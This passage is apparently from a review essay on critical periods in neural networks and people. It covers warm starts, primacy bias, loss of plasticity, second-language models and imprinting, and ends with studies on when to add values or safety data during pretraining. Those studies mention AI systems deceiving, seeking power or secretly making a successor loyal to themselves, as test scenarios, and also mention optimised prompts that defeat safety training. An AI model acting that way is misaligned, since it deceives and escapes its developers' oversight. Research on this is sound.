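where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $p$ is a small random number. In a simple network, shrinking the weights leaves the preferred answer unchanged but makes the network less confident. For example, if the last layer gives two labels scores of 4 and 0, the network gives the first a probability of 98%. Halving the last layer's weights halves the scores, and the probability falls to 88%.

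A confident network gets much larger gradients from new images than from familiar ones, so the new images dominate training. Shrinking the network's weights brings the gradients closer in size. With a suitable shrinkage factor $\lambda$, the network generalised about as well as a newly initialised one and still trained faster.

*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) finds that modern networks usually keep the ability to fit new data after a warm start but generalise less well than networks trained from scratch. It also finds that training on altered copies of the training images improves accuracy but does not close this gap.

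### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a poor start also affects the data, because an agent that behaves badly collects less useful experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, they let it collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone before continuing as normal. The robot had still not recovered after nearly a million further steps.

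In a second experiment, an agent that updated its networks nine times per step performed badly. To test whether poor data was the cause, Nikishin and colleagues gave the agent's stored experience to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the first agent had failed to learn from them.

Their remedy was to periodically reset the last layers of the agent's networks, or the whole network if it was small, while keeping the stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly. Resets raised scores by about a quarter on a set of Atari games and by about a third for two algorithms on simulated robots. Deleting the stored experience as well was very harmful. An animal trainer could not use this method, because an animal has no separate, complete record of its experience from which to relearn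 a skill.

Resets do not help every agent, and they made no real difference in a task that the robot already learned reliably without them. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, also found that the benefit depended on the task. They tested a gentler method, which adds random noise to the weights and uses Fisher information to set how much each weight receives. On a simulated humanoid, the average score was 150 with this method, 120 with resets and 95 with neither. On simple tasks such as swinging a pendulum, all three did about equally well.

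Falzari and Sabatelli identify primacy bias by a rise and fall in Fisher information, the pattern that Achille and colleagues had seen in image networks. Falzari and Sabatelli's method lowered the peak and improved scores on hard tasks, which is better evidence than the similarity between the patterns alone. But the method also added noise to the weights, and simpler kinds of noise helped too, so Fisher information may be a symptom of primacy bias rather than its cause.

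### Networks that stop learning

In the examples so far, the harm came from what a network learned first. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied a loss of the ability to learn that builds up over a long sequence of tasks. They trained a network to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, such as cats and houses, then trained it on one new pair after another. The pairs did not become harder, but accuracy on new photographs fell from as much as 88% on early pairs to about the level of a linear network, or lower, by the 2,000th pair.

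Dohare and colleagues distinguish this growing difficulty in learning new tasks from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network becomes worse at old ones. They also trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping the old images in training. At first the earlier learning helped, but after 40 classes the network began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same classes. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower.

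This decline can happen even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant learning to walk on a floor with constant friction improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse. By 20 million, it failed in every episode. Most of the units in its network had become inactive, and the network's weights had kept growing.

Several remedies for loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things, work by limiting the size of the weights or adding variety to them. A penalty on large weights helped in many cases, as did shrink and perturb. The most reliable method was continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each step. Adam, which many engineers use by default, made the loss of plasticity worse.

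The network gradually loses its ability to learn, whichever tasks come first. This is a poor match for a critical period, because no early window matters more than the rest. Most of the tests by Dohare and colleagues measured accuracy on new images. A drop in that accuracy could mean that a network had stopped fitting the training images or only that it generalised worse.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether a network could still fit its training data. They gave images of handwritten digits random labels and replaced these with new random labels for each task. The labels followed no rule, so the network had to memorise them. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks, which showed that it could no longer learn new labels.

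Most experiments of this kind switch abruptly from one task to the next. When Liu and Mou introduced the new labels in small steps, the network lost much less plasticity. Its accuracy still declined with two large steps, but stayed nearly perfect with steps of 2%. In a text task with a rule to learn, gradually replacing old examples with new ones also preserved accuracy on unseen text.

They support this with a theorem. If the network is near the bottom of a bowl in the loss landscape, and each small change of task moves and stretches the bowl only slightly, gradient descent with small enough learning steps follows the bottom. The theorem assumes that the bowl still exists after every change, so it does not cover tasks that make an old solution useless.

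The result for digits may also depend on how Liu and Mou changed the labels. They faded the old labels until every answer was equally likely and then faded in the new ones. Training at the halfway point pushed the network's confidence down, much as shrink and perturb does. The text task had no such halfway point, so this cannot account for all the benefit. Abrupt tests may therefore exaggerate how much plasticity a network would lose in ordinary use.

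### When the features stop changing

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) offers a common explanation for the warm-start and primacy results. A network's features, the patterns its inner layers detect, change a great deal early in training. Later, the network may fit new data by recombining the features it already has, which researchers call lazy learning. If those features suit only the old data, the network can fit the new training examples and still generalise badly.

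Lyle and colleagues compare this with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. They trained a small network to add two numbers on a clock face with 117 positions, using a fifth of the possible sums. It usually got all of these right within about a thousand steps. Whether it went on to solve the rest depended on whether its updates were large enough to change its features.

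What matters is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. In a network whose answers do not change when all its weights grow in proportion, the effective learning rate for gradient descent is

$$\tilde\eta=\frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate and $\|\theta\|$ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter. Weights tend to grow during training, so a network can become harder to change even when the engineer keeps the learning rate constant. This might help to explain why early blur did lasting harm at a constant rate, although nobody measured the weights for that purpose.

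Lyle and colleagues kept the size of the weights roughly constant and raised the learning rate again late in training. The clock network then found the rule, even after several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for it to do so. In a warm-start experiment on CIFAR-10, networks first trained on 10%, 50% or all of the images reached the same final accuracy. When the size of the weights was not controlled, raising the learning rate changed the features less and did not close the accuracy gap between the networks.

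New features are not always better. In one version of the clock network, a high effective learning rate was not enough for the network to learn the rule, and its design also had to be changed. In Atari games, repeatedly raising the rate helped some agents and made others unstable. The best results came from raising it repeatedly early on and then keeping it low.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

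RLVR starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, so it is a natural place to look for primacy bias. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first ran a small test on handwritten digits. They pretrained a network on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. It did eventually learn them, so the early training slowed learning here but did not prevent it.

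They then examined published language models. For each one, they built an approximation by assuming the features had not changed since the previous stage of training, and measured how far its predictions were from the real model's. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but about 13 and 18 for two trained on written answers. Reinforcement learning had apparently left the features almost unchanged. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in their training data and starting points.

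To see how this affected learning, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on competition mathematics. It improved most on problems it could already solve fairly often, and improved little on the hard ones even when trained only on those. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
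|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on the hard problems gave better results than the other two kinds of training on every test. But it improved on the untrained model by only about one percentage point or less, and on Minerva it did slightly worse than the untrained model.

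Sparse reward, rather than primacy bias, could be the main reason for the slow progress on hard problems. It would slow the model down even if its features could change easily. This explanation could also apply to the digit network, which seldom guessed the rare digits after its uneven pretraining. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by matching the number of successful answers on easy and hard problems and checking whether the hard ones still lagged behind.

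The usual test for primacy bias, a comparison with a fresh network, is also useless here. A language model with random weights would never solve a mathematics problem, so RLVR would add nothing without pretraining, even though pretraining may limit what RLVR can add.

When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on the hard problems from 512 steps to 2,048, the model kept improving on problems it could not solve before, but it began to forget easier ones and its overall score fell. Adding the easy problems back is not a simple fix, because training on the full set had lowered the score on all three tests.

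## Critical periods in models of language and speech

Most people who learn a new language as adults keep an accent and continue to make grammatical mistakes, while those who start as small children are often hard to tell from native speakers. This may be because the brain loses plasticity as it matures, much as the molecular brakes limit change in the visual cortex, or because a well-practised first language interferes with learning a second. Several groups have tried to distinguish between these explanations by training networks on one language and then another.

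### Three claims about people

People use the phrase "critical period for language" for three claims. The first is that someone who starts learning a first language late never fully masters it. The second is that someone who starts a second language late learns it less well. The third is that a first language becomes hard to lose once a person has used it for long enough.

*First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* points out that researchers cannot use the general population to test claims about learning a first language late, because almost every hearing child hears a language from birth. Much of the evidence comes from deaf people who had no accessible language until they were exposed to a sign language. People who learn American Sign Language from birth or early childhood handle its word structure better than those who start late.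 In *Rethinking the critical period for language*, Mayberry and Kluender (2017) argue that such cases are a clearer test than second-language learning, because people who learn a second language later can build on the grammar and brain circuits of the first.

There is much more evidence on second languages, and it is more disputed. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, analysed an online grammar quiz taken by 669,498 people. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar is preserved until age 17.4 and then declines steadily. *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022) reanalysed the same data and found that a model without a sudden break fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people who moved to an English-speaking setting early. Late starters can do very well. Mayberry and Kluender describe two women who were first exposed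 to Egyptian Arabic in their early twenties, one of them entirely self-taught. Eight of 13 teachers judged their speech to be native-like. Flege, in *A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning*, suggests that late learners may do worse because they hear less of the language, and from less fluent speakers, rather than because their brains have matured.

Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language, but children can. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Korean-born adoptees in France who no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

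A person who no longer recognises a language may still retain some of it. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described savings, the tendency to relearn forgotten material faster than it was first learned. Some adoptees show savings for the sounds of their birth language, but the World Economic Forum's *How brains store forgotten birth languages* (2014) describes the advantage as minor and reports that some studies found none.

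Brain recordings can detect traces of an early language without any relearning. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* (Norrman, Bylund and Thierry, 2021) tested adults who had left China for Sweden at an average age of 18 months and knew no Chinese. They watched a silent comedy while a repeated syllable played, with an occasional change of tone, which matters only in Chinese, or of vowel, which matters only in Swedish. More than 15 years after adoption, the adoptees' brains responded more strongly to the tone change than to the vowel change, as those of native Chinese speakers did. Native Swedish speakers responded about equally to both. Adoptees with stronger responses to the tone change did not have weaker responses to the vowel change, so the traces of Chinese did not seem to interfere with Swedish.

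### Separating age from experience

A person's current age is the age at which they started learning a language plus the years since, so researchers cannot vary one of these while holding the other two fixed. For example, two people who have practiced for the same number of years but started at different ages are also different ages when tested. The problem is worse for adoptees, because age at adoption is also the length of exposure to the birth language. A link between age at adoption and the response to tones could therefore reflect either maturity or experience, though Norrman and colleagues found no such link.

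Even the age at which final proficiency begins to fall is a misleading guide to when learning ability declines. Hartshorne and colleagues give the example of an ability that stays constant until age 15 and then collapses, in a language that takes ten years to master. Anyone who starts after age five has less than ten years to learn before the collapse, so final proficiency falls with starting age from five onwards, ten years before the ability itself changes. They needed a very large sample and a mathematical model to infer learning ability from test scores.

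A network does not mature unless a programmer makes it, and an experimenter can keep its learning rate constant. But the experimenter still cannot change when training on a second language starts without also changing the amount of training. A later start means less practice in the second language if total training is fixed, or more total training if practice in the second language is fixed.

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained each text model for 64,000 steps. Each model had one of 15 first languages, and English was added at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so that models that started English late would not learn it with smaller updates. These models still saw less English, so their lower proficiency is not evidence of a critical period.

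### Text models in two languages

Constantinescu and colleagues instead fixed the amount of training in each language. They wanted to test two strong claims: that critical-period effects require an innate mechanism, and that every successful learner shows them. A network that showed the effects without such a mechanism would refute the first claim, and a network that learned successfully without showing the effects would refute the second.

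They used two standard designs with about 130 million weights each. GPT-2 predicts the next token, and RoBERTa fills in tokens hidden from a sentence. Each language supplied 600 million tokens, which the models read six times. In the main experiment the first language was German or Finnish and the second was English. They compared five schedules:

- English only, with twice as much English text
- both languages mixed from the start
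- the first language, then English alone
- the first language, then both mixed
- the first language, then English with a penalty for changing important weights

Without the penalty, the models did not show the human pattern. Models trained on German or Finnish before English did as well in English as models trained on both languages together, or slightly better. Models trained only on English did best. Models trained on English first lost almost all their English after training switched to the second language. Training for 48 passes through each language instead of 6 did not prevent the loss of the first language.

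However, comparing a late start with a mixed start is not quite fair, because the model trained on mixed data had to retain both languages, while the model that started late could overwrite its first. When late-starting models also had to retain their first language, GPT-2's English got worse and RoBERTa's got better, so this comparison is inconclusive.

To reduce plasticity, Constantinescu and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation, a method for preventing catastrophic forgetting. Once the first language is complete, it changes the loss to

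$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the second language, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the first, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$ for the first language, so the penalty is heaviest on the weights that matter most to that language.

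Suppose the first language leaves a single weight at 1, the loss on the second is $(\theta-5)^2$, and $F$ is 1. The combined loss is lowest at $(5+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. Without a penalty, the weight goes to 5, the best value for the second language. With $\lambda=1$ it stops at 3, and with $\lambda=9$ at 1.4, however long training continues. With a low learning rate and no penalty, the weight would still reach 5, but more slowly. In the full models, English likewise levelled off early, and extra training barely improved it.

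With the penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well, so one change produced both human effects. The setup makes this less surprising, because the penalty is meant to protect the first language, and Constantinescu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the models ended up about equally good at both languages. The method reveals little about how a brain might lose plasticity. The penalty's effect also depends on the setting. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, applied the GPT-2 value of $\lambda$ to a tiny model and found almost no effect on how its main layers represented sentences, though they ran each condition only once.

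*Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition* (Mita, Yoshida and Oseki, 2025) adds a working memory that grows during training. This is closer to Elman's idea of starting small than to a loss of plasticity.

The main weakness of the 2024 experiment is that the learning rate fell during training on the first language and was reset for the second, as is usual in fine-tuning. Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have artificially raised the models' plasticity. In image networks, restoring the rate repaired most of the harm from early blur, so the same step could have hidden a critical period here. The models must also count as successful learners for the results to refute the claim that every successful learner shows these effects. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, GPT-2 scored about 75%, while people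 agree with the test's answers 89% of the time.

### Learning to tell sounds apart

Children first encounter language as sound, and late learners differ most obviously from native speakers in their accent. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) therefore trained HuBERT, a network that learns from recordings without transcripts. HuBERT sorts short stretches of sound into groups and learns to predict the group of a hidden stretch from the sound around it. The recordings were of parents talking to small children at home, with the children's speech removed.

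Koga and colleagues paired English with Japanese (106.5 hours of each) or French (81.6 hours of each). They saved copies of the network at ten points in its first-language training, from 5,000 to 120,000 steps, and trained each copy for another 120,000 steps on the second language. They then tested the networks on sets of three short English sound sequences. For example, a network might be given "dig" and "dog" from one speaker and "dig" from another. It passed if its internal response to the second speaker's "dig" was closer to its response to the first speaker's "dig" than to its response to "dog".

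Accuracy stayed the same or improved when networks started English later, after longer training in Japanese or French. When networks learned English first and then trained only on another language, those with the most English training lost the most accuracy, while those that had stopped English early improved. People show the opposite pattern in both cases. Koga and colleagues conclude that critical periods are not an inevitable result of statistical learning.

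Two features of the design may have favoured these results. First, the networks' sound groups in the second language came from the saved first-language copy. A copy trained for only 5,000 steps presumably produced poorer groups than one trained for 120,000, which would put early starters at a disadvantage for a reason that has no human equivalent. Second, the study measured forgetting as the change in accuracy, and a network that stopped training on English after 5,000 steps had learned so little that its accuracy could not fall far.

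None of the networks trained first on another language became as good at English sounds as networks trained only on English, even though they had as many steps of English training. The early training therefore did some lasting harm. However, the gap was widest after a short first-language stage, whereas a critical period would predict a wider gap after a longer one.

### Relearning a lost language

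In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled international adoption with speech recognisers, networks that turn recordings into text. They were looking for effects that ordinary performance tests could miss. Each network had 109 million weights, with 12 encoder layers to process the sound and 6 decoder layers to write the words. The training data were about 1,000 hours each of English, French and German.

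In most experiments, Plantinga and colleagues switched the language abruptly after 8,400 updates, when the network had basic proficiency but was still far from its best. They kept all the weights and left out the usual late decay of the learning rate. The rate rose over the first 12,000 updates and did not fall afterwards, so a falling rate cannot have locked in the early learning. If anything, the network took larger steps in its new language than in its old one.

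A network that switched from German to French lost its German within about 4,000 updates. To measure this, the experimenters connected its changing encoder to the decoder of a German-only network. The pair predicted 25.9% of the next tokens correctly. With shuffled input, the decoder could rely only on the preceding text and still predicted 25.4%, so it was getting almost no information from the sound. The network's accuracy on French reached 93.6%, against 93.7% for a network trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

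This shows that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but some information about German could have survived in another form. Plantinga and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier to identify German speech sounds from the activity in each layer. The classifier did better on the adoptee networks than on French-only ones, mostly in layers 1–4, which respond to basic features of sound, and less so in layers 5–8.

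They also played 500 German clips to different networks and recorded which clips produced similar activity. They then scored each network's resemblance to a German-only network, with a French-only network set at zero. The adoptee network scored 8.3% in layers 1–4, and its score stopped falling after about 15,000 updates in French. A network that had switched from English to French scored 6.3%, so much of the trace seems to reflect what English and German have in common. Traces in the higher layers were close to zero.

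The adoptee networks were then trained on German again. They reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only networks and 12.8% fewer than networks that had started with English. These figures imply that early English saved only about 2% of the steps relative to French-only training, although it left a trace about three-quarters as large as German's. The similarity measure evidently misses much of what makes relearning faster.

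To find which layers were responsible for the advantage, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between adoptee and French-only networks. After each exchange, they trained the edges of the transplanted group on French for 2,000 steps, with the rest of the network frozen, and then trained both networks on German. Because each network had received layers from the other, any general damage from the exchange should have affected them about equally. If a group of layers is responsible for the advantage, exchanging it should shrink the gap between the two networks.

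Exchanging layers 1–4 left the smallest gap. This is better evidence than the classifier or the similarity scores, because the experimenters altered the suspected cause. Those layers may not account for the whole advantage, though. The French-only network had received the adoptee's lower layers, so it should have become the faster learner if only those layers mattered. A gap that closes without reversing suggests that the rest of the network contributed too.

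Plantinga and colleagues attribute the traces of German to the position of the lower layers. The higher layers depend on them, so changing them would disrupt the whole network, while a higher layer can change with little effect on the rest. A simpler possibility is that French needs many of the same basic sound features as German, so training on French did not need to change them much. The nearly equal French scores fit this second explanation, since the remaining traces did no obvious harm. Training on a second language with very different sounds could help decide between the two explanations. If the lower layers resist change, the traces should survive and the model should perform worse on the new language.

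### Different tests of a critical period

The studies disagree less about how the networks behaved than about what counts as a critical-period effect.

| Study | Training task | Second language | First language after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantinescu and colleagues | Predict missing or next tokens in text | A late start was as good as a mixed start, or slightly better | Almost entirely lost without the penalty |
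| Koga and colleagues | Predict hidden stretches of speech | A later start was as good or better | Longer training led to greater loss |
| Plantinga and colleagues | Transcribe speech | Matched French-only networks | Lost in performance, but quicker to relearn |

The adoptee networks would also fail the tests in the first two studies, because they did not retain their first language and it did not stop them from mastering the next. Like human adoptees, they kept a hidden trace of the first language, which the other two groups of researchers did not look for. Text models may keep one too. When Constantinescu and colleagues stopped training models on English, scores fell less on a set of tasks that involved some retraining in English than on a test with no retraining. They think the retraining let the models relearn English, but they did not compare these models with ones that had never seen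 it.

The training tasks also differ in ways that affect what can survive. A text model receives its words ready-made and lacks the sound-processing layers where Plantinga and colleagues found the strongest traces. *Beetle* (2026) notes that studies have no single recipe for a second-language model and differ in when they introduce the second language and how strongly they protect the first.

A first language can also affect a text model in other ways. Issam and colleagues counted the English sentence pairs that an English-only model judged correctly and a bilingual model got wrong. The number of these errors correlated much more strongly with the grammatical distance between the two languages when English came late (a magnitude of 0.74) than when both languages started together (0.37). They also trained models on the same unequal amounts of the two languages in mixed order. Placing a translation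 in the other language before an English sentence changed fewer of these models' judgements than when English came late, so the order of learning mattered as well as the amount.

Savings show that experience has a lasting effect, but not that it has to come early. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained networks on ten tasks in turn and found very similar savings for the first task and the later ones. Plantinga and colleagues varied how long networks trained on their first language. In three of four language pairs, the trace was largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates, which they call an optimal window. But the first language always came at the start of training. To test for a critical period, they would need to give another network the same amount of German halfway through its French training and see whether it saved fewer steps.

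### Should learning be the default explanation?

Plantinga and colleagues propose treating the effects of ordinary learning as the null hypothesis for human critical periods. Anyone who credits biological maturation would then have to show that an effect is larger than learning alone would produce. They reason that experience shapes all learners, whereas a maturational timetable is an extra assumption. They claim only to have limited what biology is needed to explain, not to have ruled it out.

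The proposal is persuasive for adoptees. A network without a maturational timetable kept traces of a lost language, so the traces alone are poor evidence that a biological window has closed. The network may not have had "fixed plasticity", because growing weights may have lowered its effective learning rate. But that loss of plasticity would also come from learning, so it would not support the argument from maturation.

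The proposal works less well for second languages. As a null hypothesis, these networks mostly predict that a late start does little or no harm. Adult learners have more difficulty than that, which would favour maturation over learning. A defender of the learning explanation could reply that these networks are poor models of people, but the same objection would weaken the adoptee result. Differences in how much adults hear and practise could also explain the gap, without a biological window or interference from the first language.

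Researchers cannot yet use the networks to predict the effects of learning a first language late. Constantinescu and colleagues did not test this case because they would have had to train a network on something other than language first, since a deaf child without access to sign language still spends years seeing, moving and dealing with other people.

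## Imprinting and the timing of value training

A gosling learns whom to follow within a day or so of hatching and may keep that attachment until it is grown. Some AI researchers hope for a similarly lasting effect in language models. They suspect that values a model learns early in training will survive better than values developers add at the end. Three groups tested versions of this idea in 2026.

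### How lasting imprinting is

*Konrad Lorenz, 1903–1989* describes the classic experiment, in which Lorenz divided a greylag goose's eggs into two groups. The goose hatched one group, and those goslings followed her. The others hatched in an incubator and followed Lorenz. He then put all the goslings together in a box, away from the goose and himself. Afterwards they still separated according to whom they had met first. Later investigators placed imprinting in ducks and geese between 12 and 17 hours after hatching, which encouraged the idea of a critical period with an irreversible result.

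Experiments on chicks have since revised this account. The start of the window depends partly on how long the embryo has been developing, but the end depends on what the chick has seen. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reports abundant evidence that imprinting itself can close the window. A chick that has imprinted approaches the familiar object and avoids new ones, so it appears unable to learn about them. Yet if it is kept with a new object for long enough, it will imprint on that too.

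*Is imprinting such a special case?* divides imprinting into two changes. The chick's brain first forms a representation of the object, and that representation then captures the systems that control following. The second change could end the imprinting window even though the chick can still learn to recognise other things.

A network with no built-in timetable can behave in the same way. O'Reilly and Johnson (1994), in *Object Recognition and Sensitive Periods*, simulated part of the chick's brain with a network whose connections strengthen when the units at both ends are active together. According to McCabe, the network's window closes once learning has gone far enough, and a second object can partly replace the first. This happens only with suitable settings, which the modellers chose. In real chicks, the timing also depends on chemistry. Thyroid hormone can keep the window open for several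 more days, though not beyond about ten days after hatching, according to McCabe's 2026 review.

An imprinted preference can be reversed, but the first object keeps an advantage. In one experiment, chicks met a green ball and then a blue one, or the reverse. They soon preferred the first ball, but after a long time with the second they preferred that. When other experimenters isolated chicks for three days after the second object, the original preference came back. In a further experiment, this happened whichever object had come first, so it is unlikely that the chicks had forgotten both objects and simply liked one of them better.

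In *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021) tracked chicks continuously for six days. Chicks that spent one day with a first object and then two days with a second later spent 63% of their time near the second. The second object was both more recent and shown for twice as long, so this result, like those of the language model studies, doesn't separate the effect of order from the effects of amount and recency.

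Chicks also have an innate bias towards certain shapes. Experimenters took apart a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken, and showed its parts to chicks with almost no visual experience. The chicks approached features of the head and neck, and later work narrowed these down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The bias is loose enough that they also approached a stuffed polecat. Lorenz had described a similar trigger in adult birds in *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937). His tame jackdaws attacked him when he held one of them, and also when he carried a wet black bathing suit.

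This bias affects how long an attachment lasts. Lemaire and colleagues cite studies in which imprinting on a live hen was irreversible. In their own experiment, some chicks spent one day with one object and the next two days with another, then chose between the first object and an unfamiliar one. They spent 83% of their time near the first object if it was blue, a colour that attracts inexperienced chicks, but 42% if it was green. Imprinting on an artificial object therefore seems to have a sensitive period, with a lasting advantage for the first object, while imprinting on a hen may be permanent.

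### The case for early values

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives one reason to expect early training to matter for values. On this account, a reward strengthens whatever internal process led to the rewarded action in that situation. Over time these processes become "shards", each of which pushes the agent towards certain outcomes in certain situations. Early shards influence what the agent does, and so which rewards it receives later. An agent that first earns reward by collecting coins will go where there are coins, earn more of the same reward, and seldom encounter other rewards that might have led it to value other things.

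An imprinted chick similarly narrows its own experience by avoiding new objects. This mechanism requires that a learner's actions affect what it learns from, as they do in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the developer picks the text, so the model's values don't affect what it is trained on. If early values persist during pretraining, there must be another reason, such as the changes in features and weights that cause primacy bias.

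Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue separately for teaching values during pretraining, where "the deepest imprints on a model are made". They call the current practice of adding values afterwards a superficial fix, and propose raising a model more like a child, with values as part of what it learns from the start. By the end of ordinary pretraining, they argue, a model has absorbed most of its ways of reasoning, along with whatever values the text implied, and it may be too late for deep alignment.

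The proposal is to rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator. The model would read an account by someone reading *Moby Dick* today, instead of the text alone. It might read a grandfather's explanation of forestry, with remarks on looking after the land, instead of an encyclopaedia entry. The material would progress from simple to complex, with definitions of honesty before dilemmas in journalism and medicine. Existing language models would do the rewriting.

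Aydin and colleagues offer no experiments, and they acknowledge the danger of relying on a comparison with children. They also accept that their approach has drawbacks, since a developer would have to settle on a set of values before training began, and customers who want a neutral model to adapt might not want this one.

The best argument for model raising is more about mixing values with other material than about timing. If values accompany every fact and skill, the model may have difficulty using the skills without the values. A model that saw the values only in the first tenth of its training would not form this link for anything it learned later. Model raising therefore predicts a benefit from teaching values throughout training, whereas imprinting predicts that early values will last even without repetition.

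### Experiments with unequal amounts of data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, requests paired with refusals, and harmful passages with a warning tag scattered through them. They trained each model only on harmless text until the safety data was introduced, and a fourth model only on harmless text throughout.

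The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, right after pretraining and also after instruction training. The model trained only on harmless text was the least safe right after pretraining. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Starting at 20% gave the safest results after this fine-tuning.

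The researchers also tried a search method that keeps ten draft continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag. With this method, the model given safety data from the beginning did best on ordinary harmful requests, presumably because it had the most practice with the tag. Against prompts that a program had optimised to defeat each model, the models first given safety data 20% and 60% of the way through training again did better.

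The models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data. The first model trained on 600 billion tokens of the mixture containing it, the second on 480 billion and the third on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data. They suggest that a model benefits from learning basic language and facts first, and that very early safety data may teach it only shallow rules.

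The reply rules out the amount of safety data as the whole explanation. But starting midway through pretraining could also work best because the amount has two opposing effects, if safety data helps but leaves less room for ordinary text. The experiment can help a developer decide when to start adding safety data, but it leaves the imprinting question open. It cannot show whether what a model learns early from safety data lasts after that data stops, because every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining.

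Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the end of training instead. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. The midtraining data included synthetic documents, such as news articles and research papers, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one set of documents the AI behaved well, and in the other it deceived people, sought power or otherwise misbehaved.

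Some models were trained on the documents throughout, some only in midtraining (the last 9%) and some only in an extra billion tokens at the end (the last 1%). All then had the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on conversations and training on pairs of better and worse responses. Tice and colleagues tested the models by describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. For example, a model designing its own successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action when given no extra instructions about how to behave.

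| When the model met the documents | Good conduct, before post-training | Good conduct, after | Misconduct, before post-training | Misconduct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Last 9% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Last 1% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, the latest documents had the largest effect in both directions, although the late models saw about 0.5 billion tokens of them and the other models saw about 5.5 billion. After post-training, documents about good conduct in the last 1% still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit of having them throughout, and those in the last 9% gave about half. When an instruction told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the share rose to nearly all for the last 1% and about four-fifths for the last 9%.

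One comparison in the table does look a little like imprinting, in that values present from the beginning held up better. Post-training raised misaligned choices by 4 percentage points in the model trained throughout on documents about good conduct, but by 14 and 18 points in the two trained on them late. However, the first model was also trained on eleven times as many of these documents, which alone could explain the difference.

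The misconduct results show the opposite of imprinting, in which a chick stays attached to the first object it meets. A model that read about misbehaving AI throughout its training ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than one that never read the documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily remove a behaviour the model already represents clearly. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

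### The same reflections early or late

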